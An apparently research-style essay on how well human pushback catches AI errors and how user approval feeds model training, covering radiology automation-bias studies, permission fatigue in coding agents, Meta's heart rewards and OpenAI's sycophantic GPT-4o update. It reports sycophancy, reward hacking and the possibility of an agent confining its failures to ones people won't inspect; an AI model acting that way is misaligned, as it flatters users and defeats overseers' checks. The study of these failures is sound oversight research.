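Losing a skill weakens pushback only if the skill helps people catch errors. Experience with the AI tool might also help people catch them. A bookkeeper who has never used a chatbot knows a lot about sales tax, while a shop owner who has used one every day for a year may know which jobs it tends to get wrong. Studies of doctors mostly test knowledge of the subject, while records from coding agents also show what people do as they get used to the tool.

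### Experts who receive wrong advice

The clearest comparisons come from medicine, where researchers plant errors in advice and see which doctors overrule it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

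| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

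The table also gives false-objection rates, because a radiologist who sees a right suggestion and gives a wrong rating must have rejected it. That happened about 20 percent of the time among the inexperienced and 18 percent among the very experienced. The experts were therefore better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and a general readiness to disagree can't explain their advantage. Their hit rates are at least as high as the figures in the last column, since a radiologist can reject a wrong rating and replace it with another wrong one. But with only 27 radiologists in three groups, the size of the gap is uncertain.

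Distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect experts much from wrong advice. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. About half were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Radiologists, but not the other physicians, thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate regardless of which source the physicians were told it came from.

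In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) similarly found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. Good AI support helped the least experienced most, which suggests one reason why beginners so rarely reject AI advice. Someone who can barely read a mammogram is better off accepting ratings from a system that is usually right, but will then accept its errors too.

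These results support the link between skill and useful objections. If very experienced radiologists slipped to the level of beginners, they would correct fewer than half as many wrong AI suggestions as before. But even with no loss of skill, they would miss many.

There is less evidence about factual questions. The PRISM user who knew Italian comics and caught the model inventing things is a good example of how knowledge can help, but one case can't show how often knowledgeable users catch errors.

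### Knowing the subject when an agent writes the code

Unlike radiologists reading mammograms, people who use coding agents can check the AI's work by running the program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catching the month-end case that the script gets wrong.

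Expertise seemed to help users recover when sessions went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, experts still reached a success verifiable from the record 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up without any code written in 19 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month, among other things.

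Users didn't need to master the subject. Across all sessions, verified success was 15 percent for novices and between 28 and 33 percent for users at intermediate level or above. They didn't need to be programmers either. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. A shop owner who understands sales tax may therefore supervise a pricing program reasonably well without being able to write one.

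However, this is partly circular as evidence that experts object more accurately. The model's expertise ratings took into account whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so people who made good corrections were more likely to be rated as experts. The success measure also misses errors that nobody noticed, such as a hidden security flaw in a program that passes its tests.

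Experts also have more to check. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. If errors were equally common per word, an expert would have to catch 81 percent of them to let through no more per prompt than a novice who catches none. The share needed is likely lower in practice, because experts give more precise instructions and so probably get output with fewer errors per word. Still, an expert who catches a larger share of errors than a novice may not let fewer through.

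One experiment suggests that many people who could recognise a problem don't look for it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent, which asked for permission before taking certain actions. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers probably didn't become less able to recognise a dangerous command during a session, so fatigue or habit explains the drop better than lack of knowledge.

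Anthropic doesn't report separate results for experts and novices, and it published the test to support replacing permission requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with nothing of their own at risk. In real use, customers refused 3 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed. A rejected plan may contain no error, since people might just want something else. Still, people who approve commands with little scrutiny seem to push back on proposals they have read.

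If nearly all everyday requests are harmless, nearly all refusals of them are false objections, so the 3 percent refusal rate roughly estimates the false-objection rate. A refusal would then be about four and a half times as likely when the command is dangerous (13.6 divided by 3), making it much better evidence of an error than the objections Huang studied in WildChat. The comparison is loose because the two rates come from different people and the planted command was meant to be obvious.

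### Experience with the tool

People change how they supervise an agent as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action but let them turn approval off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns (the work that follows one message) among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

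Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned when the agent is likely to make mistakes. An owner who knows that the chatbot handles formatting well but often gets tax exemptions wrong can focus on checking the exemptions, which would catch more errors for the same effort.

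The less comforting interpretation is that experienced users check less and then have more to clean up. A user who approves each action might stop a bad command before it runs, while one who lets the agent act without approval might notice the damage ten steps later and interrupt. The second user would interrupt more often despite supervising less well.

The switch in settings alone could produce the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose, for illustration, that users always interrupt 21 percent of turns when the agent runs freely and 1 percent when they approve each action, and that all sessions are equally long. If the agent runs freely in 20 percent of sessions, the overall interruption rate is 5 percent (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1). If it runs freely in 40 percent, the rate is 9 percent. These overall rates match Anthropic's figures, even though no user in the example became better or worse at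 spotting trouble.

Users who approve each action can also object by refusing one. At the 3 percent refusal rate in Anthropic's later figures, a turn with three independent requests would have about a 9 percent chance of at least one refusal. That is as high as the interruption rate among experienced users, so users who switch from approving each action to interrupting might object about as often as before.

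Many interruptions aren't objections. In 32 percent of those in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more input from them.

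The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the traits of the people who gain it. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the tool would mostly have quit long before that point. To find out whether practice improves supervision, researchers would need to plant the same errors in the work of new and experienced users and compare how many each group caught, and how soon.

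### Whether pushback has changed over time

There is no good evidence on whether people in general object less than they did a year ago. A user's 750th session reflects only that user's experience. Huang's WildChat conversations span more than two years, but the pushback rates pool them and so don't show change over time.

The data that come closest to showing a trend are from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An obvious explanation is that there was less to correct. Anthropic doesn't give the starting success rate, so it's unclear whether this explains the whole 39 percent fall.

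If success rose from 30 to 60 percent, failures fell from 70 to 40 percent, a 43 percent drop that roughly matches the drop in interventions. But if success rose from 10 to 20 percent, failures fell only from 90 to 80 percent, an 11 percent drop, and staff intervened much less often per failure. Both comparisons are inexact because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions come from all sessions. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error that both Claude and the employee missed would have counted as a success.

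Among customers, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 percent in October 2025 to 19 percent in April 2026. Anthropic also found that people were using the agent more for data analysis and documents, so the drop may reflect new kinds of work as much as better code. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

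This shows that people were giving up one form of checking, though they may have been reading the finished work just as closely. Later records will be harder to compare, because in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team customers. Refusals could fall after that date simply because the software no longer prompted users.

### Whether a few experts are enough

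The average user's skill would matter less if a few experts made most of the useful corrections and everyone else benefited. Open-source software has long relied on something like this, since one programmer who reports a bug can get it fixed for every user.

Mathematics provides a good example. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős that were listed as open. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected right away. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. One well-placed person corrected the story for everybody. (The error was in what people said about the model, though, so this wasn't pushback against an AI's answer.)

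A year later, OpenAI released far more work than one person could check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company posted an internal model's work on 372 mathematical problems, and that it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It is unclear whether an outside mathematician, an OpenAI employee or another AI system found the error, so the episode is weak evidence that expert pushback works.

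It does show how quickly a correction can spread once someone makes it. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, and welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians.

How well a few experts can protect everyone else depends on how many people see the same error. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an expert, and an expert objects to 60 percent of wrong answers. The table shows the chance that at least one expert objects to a given error, and how that chance changes if experts become half as common.

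| Users who meet the error | One user in 1,000 is an expert | One user in 2,000 is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 6% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Losing half the experts makes little difference to whether someone catches an error that 10,000 people encounter, but it matters a good deal when only 1,000 do. If the error exists only in one shop's tax table, experts elsewhere will almost certainly never see it, so whether anyone catches it depends on the owner. Much of what people ask AI to do is like this, because it involves their own files, customers and plans. A company might learn from experts that its model confuses two ways of removing tax and fix the next version, but by then the owner would already have filed the return.

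The argument also assumes that someone can identify the experts' objections. Suppose 10,000 users get the same wrong answer, and non-experts object 23.8 percent of the time, Huang's estimated rate for disputes. Experts would make six objections and non-experts nearly 2,400. If the answer were right, non-experts would still object about 1,930 times, at Huang's rate of 19.3 percent. A company could notice the difference between those totals only if it knew how often people reject correct answers on that subject, and that rate is probably much higher for vaccines than for boiling points.

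An expert's objection is much stronger evidence of an error. If experts object to 5 percent of right answers, an objection from one multiplies the odds of an error by 12, compared with 1.23 for an objection from someone else. But chat logs seldom record who is an expert, and people who are confidently wrong can sound like experts. Still, experts can often give a reason that others can check, such as the line of a proof where the sign changes, and then it is possible to act on a single objection without knowing who wrote it.

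Experts also have limited time. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, describes more than three dozen mathematicians reacting to OpenAI's release with words such as "overwhelming", and says that others are left to do the checking. About 42 percent of the released manuscripts had their main result in a form that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, could verify. For those, mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. The rest need a closer reading, and for some, only a handful of people may know the field well enough to do it.

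Those experts might not want to check AI's work. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians responded to the release by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, saying that mathematicians had never asked for this work. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement. If a few experts refuse to help, a system that depends on them suffers more than one with millions of competent users.

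### Where the experts come from

Most of today's experts learned their subject before AI could do the work for them. There may be fewer experts to replace them if fewer people train, or if trainees let AI do their exercises.

Fewer Americans are now studying computing, which suggests but doesn't show that fewer people will be able to catch AI errors. Students may be avoiding a poor job market, and enrolment had been growing unusually fast before it fell. Some of those who stayed away might never have become good at finding errors, while others may learn to program without a computing degree. Anthropic's sessions also suggest that an accountant or a biologist who understands the problem well can supervise much of the code in their own field. That knowledge is less useful for finding faults deep in the software, such as a security flaw that doesn't affect the figures in the accounts.

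Any shortage of experts would take years to appear. Someone who decided against a computing degree in 2026 would have graduated around 2030 and become a senior engineer some years after that. Until then, companies could still get plenty of good corrections from experts who trained long ago, and have little warning of the shortage.

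## How user feedback enters training, and what happens when users check less

Even an expert's correction helps later users only if a company uses it to improve a later model. Developers typically discard what users write after an answer, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026). To learn from these messages, a company has to find the feedback in its logs, turn it into a training example or a reward signal, and balance it against other signals. Objections can be lost at any stage. Signs of approval, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, are much easier to count.

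### Finding objections in the logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, made an early attempt to extract this implicit feedback. They took 300 conversations from a public collection of chats with 25 models, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 repeated or reworded the request, 24 asked for missing detail or confirmation, and 9 were praise. Users said the model was wrong in only 31, and in 18 of those they also explained how to fix the answer.

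Next, they had a language model look for feedback in the same conversations. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched the human labels. By the human reader's standard, it missed more than 40 percent of the feedback, and more than half of what it flagged wasn't feedback, though some of those cases were debatable. It never used the category for bare objections, such as "That's incorrect". When they ran it on 334,000 longer conversations, it flagged about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints or requests for every piece of praise.

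In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a better prompt to have GPT-4o-mini label every user message in 108 conversations, but it still found only 36 percent of the feedback. They also found that praise doesn't always indicate a good answer. In one of their two datasets, many of the users who praised the model were trying to get it to break its safety rules and praised it when it did, so a company that rewarded every praised answer would also reward answers that broke those rules.

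The user corrections that companies can find may not be about the errors that matter most. Lv and colleagues searched agent sessions for corrections and found about 12,000. About 7,000 of these concerned context that the agent had lost, and only 316, less than 3 percent, concerned made-up information. Agents may rarely make things up in this kind of work, or users may rarely notice when they do. Either way, training on these corrections would teach a model a lot about keeping track of a task but little about getting facts right.

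### Whether training on objections helps

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on answers that users had praised. An AI judge, GPT-4, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 78 percent of the time. But training on the same number of random chats did nearly as well, at 75 percent. The original had not been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chats would have improved it. Adding answers that users had called wrong, as examples to avoid, raised the figure only from 78 to 79 percent.

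Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint was useful. They took requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on sets of 20,000 new answers. The table shows the results for requests from WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

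| New answers used for training | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Complex questions, Vicuna | Complex questions, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, without using the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions and the worst on the long, complex ones. With requests from the other dataset, using the complaints improved only one of the two models on short questions and again made both worse on complex ones. Vicuna's score on the complex questions fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

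One possible explanation is that complaints often reveal something the user wanted but had not asked for. If the shop owner asks for a table of prices and then says, "I need it by month", a monthly table is the better answer for this owner, but a model trained to give it will add months that other people didn't request. The complex questions mostly spelled out what the user wanted, so a model that had learned to guess at unstated wishes may have followed the instructions less closely.

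Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid having to sort messages into praise and complaints. They take a reply that a model or its predecessor has already given and have the model process it again with the user's next message in view. For each word of the reply, they compare the probability the model gives it with the follow-up (*p*₂) and without it (*p*₁):

log(*p*₂ / *p*₁)

Training makes a word more likely if this score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the follow-up cuts a word's probability from 50 to 5 percent, the score is about −2.3. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Training then makes the extra words less likely, but not the "yes".

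They applied this to about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on all five tests. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 62.5 to 63.3. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on one test of general helpfulness but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions. The helpful follow-ups apparently outweighed the misleading ones, though most of these tests measure whether a response is well judged more than whether its facts are correct.

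If a model tends to give in to mistaken objections, this method would train those mistakes into it. Suppose the owner wrongly insists that the price is 96 and the model would give in. The model becomes less likely to answer "100" once it sees the objection, and training then makes it less likely to answer "100" even before any objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains a model towards what the user wants. Those assumptions don't cover an owner who wants the right price but is sure that it is 96.

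*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains on reasoning and other tasks from users' own feedback, using a fixed set of conversations. These experiments show that pushback can improve a model, but not how a model would change if it kept learning from real users as they changed how carefully they checked it.

### Rewarding answers that users like

Companies have published more about training on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether people would add a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained the model on a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts.

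They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), based on the judgements of paid annotators. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
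|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. With this increase, the chatbot became more cheerful and less helpful by the annotators' standard, and it said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

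Across ten earlier models, the predicted number of hearts closely tracked the number users later gave, and new users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to return the following week. But neither result shows that the answers were right.

Objections have almost no effect in this system, because the researchers labelled each reply only by whether it had received a heart. A reply that drew "that's wrong" got the same label as one that drew no reaction. The labels would therefore stay the same if every Meta AI user stopped objecting, but they would get worse if users began to give hearts to confident answers that they used to check and reject.

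A different team at Meta used such signals to help choose training examples, but decided not to use them as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up, and used these only to help rank candidate replies for training.

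The team had several reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the reward favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
- A thumbs-up often came at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so the reward encouraged sycophancy.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, drew a different mix of reactions from others, so the reward model could score a reply by recognising the activity.
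- The reward model paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Of the three signals the team dropped, a thumbs-down and written feedback are the closest to pushback. Under one of the signals it kept, a user who replies "no, that's wrong" within ten minutes counts as a success because the conversation continued. This makes some sense for a product meant to keep people chatting, but it would be perverse for a chatbot that helps with tax returns.

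### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval can mislead a company whose product is a general assistant, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

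In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says that a thumbs-down is often informative. But user ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included using fresher data and what ChatGPT remembered about each user.

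The checks before release gave conflicting results. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' favourable reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

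Over the following weekend, OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback. People also complained publicly and shared examples of absurd praise, which helped expose the problem. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users' ratings therefore helped cause the problem, and their complaints helped end it. Added up over many separate conversations, the ratings favoured a model that agreed with users. The complaints were about the model's behaviour as a whole, which is easier to recognise after seeing other people's conversations. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may be pleased, but may become suspicious on learning that the model also praised a much worse plan.

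Users can catch a failure that a company's own tests miss, and the company can act on it within days. But this failure was easy to notice, and the complaints worked because people at OpenAI read them and decided to act. Users and staff might not have noticed if the model had only given slightly more agreeable answers about tax exemptions.

### How much correction comes from users

No company has published how much each source of feedback contributes to its models. The available descriptions suggest that objections from ordinary users contribute little directly. For their AI characters, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared replies, rewrote poor ones and marked those that broke a character's instructions. OpenAI already had a main reward signal when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on tasks with checkable answers doesn't require user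 feedback.

Companies also use AI systems to find and penalise faults. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks with a simulated user who held back some information, so that the model would learn to ask for it. The developers noticed that the model then started asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. They added two automatic graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, and weighted each grader's penalty by how often its complaints matched human labels. The needless questions became less common.

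Users also contribute less directly, through conversations that supply the prompts companies train on. Recent prompts can be more useful than old ones. In one of Meta's live tests, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version increased the depth of users' engagement by 10.6 percent compared with one trained on older prompts. Developers can also use conversations to find where a model is failing. Meta's characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model scored English replies higher. After the team collected examples from live conversations and corrected the reward model, the rate of such failures on a hard test set fell from 75 to 1.5 percent.

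A company can learn that its model replied in the wrong language even if no user complains, because the error is visible in the log. A wrong price in a table is harder to see. The company can test whether its model removes sales tax correctly, but only the business owner knows that one item is exempt. If the owner doesn't report the error, the company's annotators and automatic tests are unlikely to find it.

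Pushback can also enter training through simulated users. Lv and colleagues studied real corrections partly to build simulators that object as tersely and as often as people do. If companies train models against such simulators, one developer's objection in 2026 could shape thousands of simulated conversations. If people later object less, or object to correct answers, simulators built from newer logs may do the same.

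Paid annotators are an imperfect substitute for careful users. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which reply in each pair was more engaging. A trained reward model picked the preferred reply about 71 percent of the time on pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy was only about 60 percent when tested against one randomly selected annotator's choice for each pair, because many of those choices were close to arbitrary. Annotators may agree more on factual questions. They can also get tired, or use a chatbot without saying so, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

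Heavy use of annotators doesn't prevent a reward from going wrong. The twelfth version of Meta's characters beat its predecessor on 70.7 percent of users' prompts according to one reward model, but on only 43.7 percent of prompts from internal testing according to another. The model had learned to score well on the first reward model in ways that didn't carry over to people. In a live test, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. User behaviour revealed the failure through a test of the finished model, not through a reward during training.

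If companies make so little direct use of objections, losing some of them when users check less may do little harm to later models. The larger risk comes from approval, which companies do use, because users who stop checking also approve more wrong answers.

### How unchecked approval could feed on itself

Mitchell and colleagues think weaker oversight could reinforce itself through training. An alert user reads an AI agent's plan closely and may refuse to approve it, while a tired user approves it quickly if the explanation sounds fluent. If a company treats careful and quick approvals alike as signs of success, training favours confident summaries, simplified plans and fewer interruptions. These changes make it easier to approve plans without thinking, so users check even less and their feedback becomes even less reliable.

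This problem can arise without anyone at the company wanting it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it arises whenever what a company measures, such as approval, differs from what it cares about, such as a correct action that someone has examined. They also raise the more worrying possibility that an agent could learn which failures a person is unlikely to inspect and confine its problems to those.

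A simple example shows how little checking it takes to prevent this, and what happens below that level. Suppose the shop owner's chatbot can give a fluent answer that is wrong or a plain answer that is right. The owner approves the fluent answer unless they check it and catch the error. They check with probability *q*, and a check catches the error 80 percent of the time, so they approve the wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.8*q*. They approve the plain answer 90 percent of the time, because it is sometimes too dull or hedged for their liking. The wrong answer earns more approval when

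1 − 0.8*q* > 0.9

which is true when *q* is below 12.5 percent.

| Share of answers the owner checks | Approval of the fluent wrong answer | Approval of the plain right answer | Which answer training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% | Right |
| 25% | 80% | 90% | Right |
| 12.5% | 90% | 90% | Neither |
| 5% | 96% | 90% | Wrong |
| 0% | 100% | 90% | Wrong |

Becoming worse at spotting errors has the same effect as checking less often, because only the share of answers checked multiplied by the share of errors caught matters. If the owner's checks catch 40 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, the threshold for the share of answers they must check doubles to 25 percent. An owner who still checks one answer in five would then reward the wrong answer.

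When a company pools the approvals of many users, *q* becomes an average. One user who checks every answer while seven check none protects the reward as well as eight users who each check one answer in eight, provided that they all see similar errors and are equally likely to leave a rating. The last condition may not hold when only one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The people who react could be much more or less careful than everyone else, and the company can't tell which from the hearts alone.

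The example leaves out an answer that is both fluent and right. If the owner approves that answer 98 percent of the time, it beats the fluent wrong one unless *q* falls below 2.5 percent. Training on approval therefore pushes the model most strongly towards fluency. It pushes the model towards error only when the model can't easily be both fluent and right, for example because the honest answer is "it depends" or the model doesn't know.

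### The evidence for each part of the loop

There is good evidence that people approve more readily as they tire or settle into a habit. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people refused far fewer of them late in a session than early on. There is also clear evidence that companies have rewarded models for user approval, such as thumbs ratings at OpenAI and hearts at Meta. It is less clear that they reward an agent when a user clicks to let it carry out an action. Mitchell and colleagues say companies often evaluate agents by how often users disapprove, but a company can use that figure to compare agents without training on it.

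Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that rewarding approval changes what a model produces, because their three chatbots differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. The changes made replies more pleasant, but the researchers didn't test whether they also made errors harder to notice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more direct danger. If raters favour replies that match their opinions, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training can then penalise an accurate answer because it contradicts the user.

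Ratings from real users suggest that approval can be high even when a conversation may be doing harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that neighbours or spies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages to a partner that the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 0.08 percent of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

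The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings differed depending on whether users seemed to have noticed the harm. They were still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret such as "it wasn't me".

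So the ratings revealed harm mainly when the user had already recognised it. The approval example assumes the same pattern, with a wrong price instead of a false belief. But people chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The researchers also couldn't see how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who is lonely or in a crisis may give a thumbs-up because they value having company, whatever they think of the advice.

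Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best. Choosing from more replies made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference that the raw ratings suggest, but it did not counteract it either. The AI grader that identified the disempowering replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

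The evidence is weakest for the last step of the feedback loop, in which outputs shaped by user approval lead people to check less. Anthropic found that users check facts slightly less when Claude produces a document or program, but this is only indirect evidence because it compares different kinds of task, and the outputs didn't come from a model trained on tired users' approvals.

No published study appears to have followed the whole loop, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". To test it, researchers would have to train one model on approvals from tired or inattentive people and another on approvals from alert ones, then give both models to new users and count the errors those users missed. They would then have to repeat the process at least once, training on the new users' approvals, to see whether the difference in missed errors grew. The GPT-4o update resembles one pass through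 the loop, but OpenAI reversed it within days, and there is no evidence that users had been checking less beforehand.

### What would break the loop

The loop stops if enough of the reward doesn't depend on users checking answers. Suppose the company in the example adds an automatic test that gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, with weight *w* on the test and 1 − *w* on approval. If nobody checks anything, the fluent wrong answer scores 1 − *w* and the plain right answer scores 0.9(1 − *w*) + *w*. The right answer scores higher if *w* is more than about 9 percent. If the test catches only half of the wrong answers, *w* has to be more than about 17 percent.

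A modest amount of independent checking can therefore make up for users not checking at all. By the same sum, a company could accidentally lose that protection if it added new signals based on approval without adjusting the others, because the test would then carry less weight. OpenAI similarly says that new signals in its April update weakened the one that had held sycophancy back.

Companies can also rely less on user approval, as Meta did when it restricted user signals to ranking examples. Or they can audit approvals against a separate measure of how well people were checking, which Mitchell and colleagues argue is necessary for preference training to be part of oversight. For example, an approval would count for less if it came from someone who had just missed a planted error.

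Developers could also wait before judging whether the user was satisfied. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, whereas Han and colleagues predicted a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise it. The low ratings from people who expressed regret suggest that later reactions could be more informative than immediate ones. An owner who approves a price table on Monday may learn from an accountant on Friday that it was wrong. The company would learn this too if the owner reported it, but many people would just fix the table.

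Independent tests are easiest to build for the errors that least need them. A company can test a model's sales tax calculations on a million invented prices without users' help. But it has no answer key for whether a business owner should drop a supplier, so it would have to rely on annotators or AI graders, and both may accept the same fluent but wrong answers that users do.

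## What scalable oversight assumes about people

A company that can't count on its users to catch errors can pay other people to look for them. Most proposals for scalable oversight rely on such people. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the difference between users and overseers with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologists who read scans with the tool are its users. Its overseers might include a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for signs that the tool is getting less accurate.

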